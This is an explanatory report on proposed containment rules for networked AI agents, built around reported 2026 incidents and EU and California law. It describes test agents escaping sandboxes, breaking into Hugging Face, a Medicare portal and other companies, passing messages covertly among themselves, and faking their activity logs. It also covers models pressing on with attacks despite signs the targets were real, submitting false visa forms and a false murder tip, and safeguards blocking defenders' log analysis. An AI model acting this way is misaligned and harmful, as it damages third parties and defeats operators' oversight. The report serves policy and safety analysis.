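# Should governments require containment standards for AI agents that can reach external networks?

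## AI agents on live networks and what containment means

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions on computer systems with little human direction. Companies use agents to write and run software, search the web, send email and, increasingly, move money. Much of this work requires external network access, meaning that the agent can reach systems outside its operator's own, usually over the internet. In the summer of 2026, several agents took actions their operators had not intended. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that models under test had left their test environments and hacked real organisations.

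These events turned a worry among AI researchers into a practical question for lawmakers. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent's actions within the systems and permissions its operator intended. A containment standard puts those measures in writing so that someone can check whether an organisation follows them. Such a standard can be voluntary, and the dispute is over whether governments should make it binding.

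Containing AI agents is usually compared to containing viruses. Gold wrote in *What went wrong* (CNN, July 2026) that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict rules against leaks, while no such rules exist to stop AI agents from escaping. The comparison is fair but limited, because nobody needs a dangerous virus to leave the laboratory, whereas for most commercial purposes an agent isn't worth paying for unless it can reach something outside its own machine.

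### What gives an agent power over outside systems

An AI agent can send an email that a chatbot can only draft. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts the tools agents use into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something: they log in to an account, run code, click through a website, make a payment, place a phone call or move a robot arm.

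Four kinds of access matter most for containment. Network reach determines which systems the agent can contact. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, make other systems treat the agent as a legitimate user. Code execution lets the agent write tools that nobody gave it. The ability to spend money or publish lets the agent take actions that the operator may not be able to undo. Operators can easily overlook how these kinds of access combine. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, but also through a browser with the user's login or through code execution with the right tokens. An operator who withholds only the Drive tool has therefore not blocked every route to the files.

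Broad access is also becoming more common. Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used open standard for connecting tools to agents. Over those 16 months action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Tools that open an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, were only about 14% of the tools on offer but 45% of downloads. (Downloads are a rough measure. They show what developers install, which may be what they are trying out and not what they rely on every day.)

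Agents need network access for ordinary tasks. A coding agent has to fetch software libraries, a travel agent has to reach the airline's website, and an agent that pays invoices needs some route to a bank. Cutting the connection would remove most of what the product does. Containing a commercial agent therefore mostly means deciding which systems it may reach, with whose permissions, and how long it may run before a person checks on it. In one survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents already restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervened.

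Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to unwanted actions, while the agent's tools determine whether that tendency results in a harmful act. Containment restricts the tools but doesn't change the tendency.

### Sandboxes and cyber evaluations

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, but sandboxes often have openings. OpenAI described a typical arrangement in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Each agent got a computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. Some jobs were supposed to run without internet access. Others needed software packages or web pages, which the agents obtained through internal services that stood between them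 and the public internet. Like any software, these services may have flaws.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that companies should isolate test models more aggressively, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre and plug in to the network there. She also wanted a manual way to cut a model's connection. Others doubt that isolation alone is enough. Sabin (2026) reported in *Forget the sandbox* that by October the security industry was looking beyond traditional sandboxes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was calling for systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test. This approach is still a form of containment, since a sandbox is only one way to achieve it.

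Sandboxes matter so much to this debate because companies use them to run cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Publicly released models have safeguards against such work. The model may refuse the request, and separate programs called classifiers screen its activity and block what looks dangerous. Testers switch some of these safeguards off because a low score could otherwise mean either that the model was unable to break in or that it was stopped from trying. The result shows the developer what the model could do at its most capable, and so how strong the safeguards need to be before release.

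The method is sound, but it means that a model often runs in its least restrained form when nobody yet knows how capable it is. Making a test realistic can also require looser containment. OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents live internet access in a July 2026 evaluation so that they could fetch their own tools as a human attacker would. A test with no connection would have been safer but would have revealed less about real attacks.

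### Training, testing and everyday deployment

Rules could cover agents in any of three settings, and the case for a rule differs from one to the next.

In reinforcement learning, a training method, the developer's software rewards a model for completing tasks. If an agent completes a task by breaking a limit, the software may reward it, which makes the next version of the model more likely to do the same. US guidance therefore asks developers to recover from such incidents in ways that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, as lawyers writing in the National Law Review explain.

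Safeguards are deliberately kept low during testing, and outside organisations do some of that testing. The AI Security Institute, a public body, and Irregular, a private company, both test OpenAI's models. A law addressed only to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (each law draws the line by computing power or revenue), would cover neither. Training and testing also don't always run on separate systems. OpenAI ran both in the same research environment, so a rule confined to evaluations could apply to a cluster of machines only some of the time.

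In everyday deployment the safeguards are on, but the operator is a customer, perhaps a bank or a hospital, that wants the agent to have wide access. In May 2026 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published guidance on adopting agents with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies noted that organisations were increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments (CISA 2026). In this setting, agents can do damage through ordinary mistakes, without any escape. Stein mentions agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A rule for deployment would bind far more organisations than a rule for training or testing, and most of them have no AI researchers on staff.

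### The three parts of a containment standard

People tend to use "containment standard" for a package of three things, which a legislature could adopt together or separately.

Containment in the narrow sense restricts the agent. It includes a list of the network addresses the agent may contact, permissions no wider than the task needs, and a reliable way to stop it. Security protects the systems around the agent by repairing known flaws, guarding credentials and preventing theft of the model's trained parameters. The two overlap more than they do for ordinary software, because a flaw that would let a human intruder in may also let an agent out. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's containment depended on the security of another supplier's software, and Ji pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about the weakness beforehand.

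Incident reporting requires an organisation to tell the owner of an affected system, a government agency or the public when something goes wrong. It doesn't stop an incident as it happens, but it gives victims a chance to change their passwords and other companies a chance to fix the same vulnerability. A government could require reporting and leave every technical decision to the companies, which is part of why reporting appeals to people who distrust detailed rules.

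### Control incidents and near misses

A reporting requirement has to define what must be reported. The most developed definition so far is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in October. It uses the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which here means AI of any capability. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

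A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator used to define the task or keep it under human oversight. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company. Examples include making payments, controlling machinery and contacting outsiders without authorisation. The agencies distinguish control incidents, which originate with the AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without instruction causes both.

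The operator's limits may be implicit. In the AI Security Institute's evaluation, the written task named the simulated networks that the agents could attack but gave no rules for using the open internet. One model registered accounts with real outside services. The institute judged that this exceeded what it had authorised, and the agencies' wording supports that judgement even though no instruction had forbidden the act.

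The "uninstructed" condition narrows the definition more than any other. It means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. Suppose a company's agent sorts incoming email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden text telling it to forward the customer list. Security specialists call this prompt injection. If the agent obeys, customer data leaks against the company's wishes, but the event does not count as a control incident because the agent followed the attacker's instructions. The definition also excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal setting an agent to break into a bank, because the criminal is the agent's operator.

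The exclusion reflects a distinction that *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) had already proposed between attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, and harm that arises through an AI system's misuse or malfunction. NIST is considering separate guidance for each, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Separate guidance makes sense for investigators, who need to know whether to look for an intruder or a fault in the agent, but it is less satisfactory for a company whose data has been taken. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is reasonable, because a reporting law that copied the definition word for word would leave hijacked agents to whatever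 cybersecurity law happened to apply.

Some cases are hard to classify as instructed or uninstructed. In one of Irregular's tests, a model was told to attack a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into the real site. The operator had named the target but plainly did not mean that site. The agencies' examples of control incidents include the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error, which suggests that this case counts as one, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

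A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent obtaining a working password for a system outside its task, then being shut down before using it, would probably qualify. Someone discovering that a test environment is connected to the internet before any agent does might also qualify. The agencies left severity scores to future work, so it remains unclear how serious an action must be to count as "significant". A statute with penalties would need to define that threshold, though a voluntary document can leave it open.

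### Kinds of rule and the main positions

Regulators have three basic ways to write a requirement. A prescriptive rule names the measures an organisation must take, for example that no agent in a cyber evaluation may have an internet connection. A performance rule names the result, for example that no agent may affect a system outside its authorised scope, and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. A management rule requires an organisation to write its own risk plan, follow it and let others check it. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguish the first two as rules about means and rules about ends, and note that regulators often combine the designs.

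In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management rules for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for a regulator to specify the right precautions in advance. They allow for prescriptive rules where a problem and its remedy are well understood. People in this debate disagree about whether the containment of test agents meets that condition.

Supporters of binding standards, including Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, argue that companies in a race will skimp on precautions unless their rivals have to take them too. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports the two senators' call for mandatory federal standards. Those who prefer reporting and liability would make companies disclose what goes wrong and pay for the damage, but let them choose their own precautions. Supporters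 of voluntary standards argue that the engineering is changing too fast to fix in law, and that agencies and companies can revise guidance much sooner than a legislature can amend a statute. Some critics think containment is the wrong target because the greater danger comes from agents that attackers control, including those built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's reach.

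## What happened in 2026 when test agents reached outside systems

Almost all the known incidents of 2026 happened during companies' and governments' own tests, before any customer was involved. The agents became connected to outside systems in different ways. At OpenAI, agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. In Anthropic's most serious cases, the connection was open by mistake and nobody knew. The UK government's testers had turned it on deliberately, and the people running several of the milder tests seem to have done the same.

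### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July

The first signs came two months before the intrusion. On May 12, an OpenAI agent in a training run left a message for other agents in a shared software service, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. By May 26, some had also reached the internet from a setting where internet access was not allowed. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know that agents had used the service as a message board, or why that mattered.

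OpenAI later found that agents had already used strangers' login details on Hugging Face on May 13 and May 26, though it has no evidence linking the May 26 activity to the break-in that followed.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. This looks like the clearest missed chance to end the activity, because the people investigating knew that agents were causing it. It continued until the service crashed late on July 4.

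OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It told the software's supplier about the flaw on July 6 and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet on July 8.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face accounts on July 10, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems that serve the company's users. They ran code on 41 servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were looking for answers to the test problems OpenAI had set them, but according to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

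About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation that investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request. Roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The counts therefore leave out May and June, and what the agents did afterwards inside OpenAI's own network.

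Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents of unknown origin. The company had detected it that week through its own AI-assisted monitoring, after the agents had spread through several internal systems over the weekend. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, told law enforcement and found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

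During the investigation, Hugging Face staff gave leading commercial models a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It began to discover its role two days later, when it received an alert about agents' activity inside its research systems. By then the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for almost a week. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two cases were probably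 connected, and publicly admitted its models' part on July 21.

Shutting everything down took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and by July 23 staff reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible had stopped. On July 29 they found one more version of it still running. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

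### Other sites that OpenAI's agents reached

In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had used four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It said it had seen no sign of wider damage to those services and promised to keep notifying their owners.

Outsiders then reported more cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on September 7 that agents had used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan published *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misaligned behaviour by its agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

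The case with the largest political effect was in Australia. On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the site had clearly refused the agent certain information and that the agent "found a way around those blocks". Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the agent's task was to look things up online, and the limits it got past belonged to the Australian government.

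The harm was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Officials also checked three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents had visited and concluded that the contact was normal. Albanese was angry mostly about the delay in telling the government. OpenAI spotted the intrusion in August but did not report it to the government until September 10, when it emailed a public mailbox for security disclosures. It said it had spent the time in between "validating and investigating the facts".

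The Australian government had not noticed the hack either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and reports that investigators would also ask why official systems had missed it. The public learned of it on September 24, two weeks after OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a later account based on officials' emails and texts, describes delays within the government too.

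### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own cyber evaluations, which record what a model wrote and did during each test. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and that in six of them a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest of these runs was in April.

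All six runs took place in tests built by Irregular. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it on. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

Four of the six runs hit the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of a fictional target. In another run, the model Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security system removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It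 stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic told Irregular about the intrusions on July 27 and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on July 30.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This raised the total to seven runs. The July search had missed the incident because the set that staff searched lacked some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

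The harm was also worse than the July report had suggested. That report said the model in the four matching-name runs had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that they acted recklessly. It had also cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but when researchers re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. The open connection let the models reach real companies, but it doesn't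 explain why they kept going once there were signs that the companies were real.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because all of them happened in one partner's tests. It sums up its earlier reporting as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". If that summary is right, a mistake at a single supplier exposed outsiders to several developers' models.

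The other two developers that admitted intrusions were Meta and Google. Meta did so in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during tests, according to *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

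### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its evaluation without isolating the agents from the internet. It ran a single challenge 122 times, across seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

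Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so that difference between the models is less informative than it looks. In the most serious episode, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on someone being alert.

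The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual outgoing data until the morning of July 28. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. General network monitoring caught the activity, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Later that day the institute withdrew all users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. It told GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project, before going public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to August 4.

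When Anthropic widened its search to tests of everyday tasks, some of which used live websites on purpose, it found that its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the real US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates them to August 2026, which fits the other coverage better. The department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

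In one such case, which Anthropic described without naming the agency involved, a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. It could not use the practice version, so it submitted the form on the real website. This kind of incident requires no break-in, because a public form accepts whatever anyone sends. The only controls that could have applied were therefore on Anthropic's side.

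In a test on July 18, another Claude model came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it as a tip. A spam filter stopped the message before it reached detectives. Anthropic said the model seemed to have been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective reading the tip could not have known that.

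Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia message on September 28 and told the police on October 7. It told the State Department about the visa forms on October 8. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, citing Axios in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, reports that Anthropic detected the incidents at the end of September. On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that notifying those affected was "not optional", but named no penalty for failing to do so.

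Anthropic had already cut live internet access for its cyber evaluations and some other high-risk tests. It then extended the cut to all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*.

### Who noticed, and how long the victims waited

The table counts the wait from the event itself to the day when the organisation running the test told those affected.

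| Who ran the test | Isolation from the internet | Who noticed | Wait before those affected were told | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face, July) | Bypassed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days, though Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | Code run on 41 servers; credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories taken |
| OpenAI (Medicare portal, June) | Online research was the task; the agent got past the portal's own limits | OpenAI, in August | 12 weeks | Non-public statistics and file names accessed; no sign of access to patient records |
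| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests (three incidents, from April) | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in July | Three to four months for the earliest; longer for one organisation that was hard to reach | Three organisations entered; user data copied and records deleted at one; harmful package run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests (January) | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in August | More than six months | Outside systems entered; no more severe than the other three on a preliminary view |
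| Anthropic (visa forms, May and August) | Apparently open on purpose | Anthropic, in late September | About five months for the May form, about two for the rest | 20 false applications, none processed |
| Anthropic (Philadelphia tip, July) | Apparently open on purpose | Anthropic, on September 28 | 81 days | False tip, stopped by a spam filter |
| AISI (July) | Open on purpose | AISI | Ten days at most for GitHub | None found |
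| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Real systems hacked |
| Google (May) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Three companies' systems entered |

Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, is the only victim in the table known to have detected a break-in by itself. In most of the other cases, the people affected depended on the developer to search old records and tell them.

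Most of the delay in notifying victims came before the developer knew about the incident. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days had passed when Anthropic found the message. Anthropic contacted the victims of the incidents from April onwards three days after finding them, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A legal deadline that started at discovery would therefore have shortened most of these delays only slightly. The main exception is the Medicare case. OpenAI knew in August and wrote on September 10, at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks later.

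The number of incidents listed for each company is a poor guide to how safe its tests are. Anthropic has the most listed partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published minor cases along with serious ones. Its first search, of 141,006 runs, missed a break-in that had happened six months earlier. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

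## What existing law requires

No law in force in July 2026 specified how OpenAI had to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act came closest, since it requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks those models pose and to report serious incidents. California required developers to publish a safety plan and report a narrow class of disasters. Similar laws were coming in New York and Illinois, and Congress had passed nothing comparable.

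### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists AI acting outside human control among those risks. They must keep the model and its hardware secure. They must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European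 Commission that enforces these rules.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

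The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. A root-cause analysis can follow later. According to act legal, the company must also send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework, although the signatory doesn't have to report each one. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If regulators and courts respect that provision, companies should be more willing to report doubtful cases.

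The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, run its own tests on a model, order corrective measures and restrict a model's availability in the EU. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the site he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

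### Does the Act reach an internal test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that this puts the Hugging Face case outside the reporting rules, because the evaluation was internal and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* similarly notes that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

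The Commission seems to be preparing a different argument. People interviewed by Bloomberg for a December 4 report said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, apparently because a company can't properly assess a model's risks if it runs the assessment dangerously. The Code of Practice offers some support, since its signatories accept reporting duties across a model's whole life, including before release, but the code is voluntary and can't widen the Act.

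*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their models or code on platforms such as GitHub may be liable despite the exemption. Release ends the exemption, whatever the researcher's purpose. OpenAI said both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved in the Hugging Face attack. If Sol was already on the EU market, its part in the attack is harder to describe as pre-market testing. For the unreleased model, the wording of the Act seems to favour Küsters. No court has ruled on either argument.

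### Was Hugging Face a "serious incident"?

Even if the Act does reach internal tests, OpenAI had to report only a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
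- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Fischer and Presta say in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack, which did not obviously cause any of these harms. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the definition covers the attack, though they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Commission guidance supports their conclusion by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The code's five-day deadline for such breaches also suggests that they count, but it might apply only to breaches that lead to one of the four harms.

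The answer may depend on whose data the agents took. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of Europeans' personal data would give the Commission a much better case than damage to servers would. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says the classification would depend on consequences still under investigation. At the time, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

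OpenAI told the Commission about the attack anyway. Officials said on July 31 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. The Commission confirmed that filing on September 7 but did not say when it had arrived or which provision it came under. Hennis finds the wiki case hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, and suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to disclose more. A company's report is therefore weak evidence that the law required one.

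### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies that received them. The requests are legally binding, and a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

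In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on October 9 that the first requests to leading developers included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

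The Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had still not opened formal proceedings by December 6, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the expected proceedings. Bloomberg had reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

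### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. They must send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

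All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, from a large developer that fails to report. The reports are confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill's official summary, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The public may therefore never learn of a reported incident.

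The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack met none of them. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" around it. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

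KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena think the case arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that it involved deception, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to show.

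Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of the hack.

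The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local's summary, they found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because the attack caused limited damage and the link to a catastrophe is disputable. But a company has to settle that question before it knows whether to report, and Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to provide the information needed to answer it.

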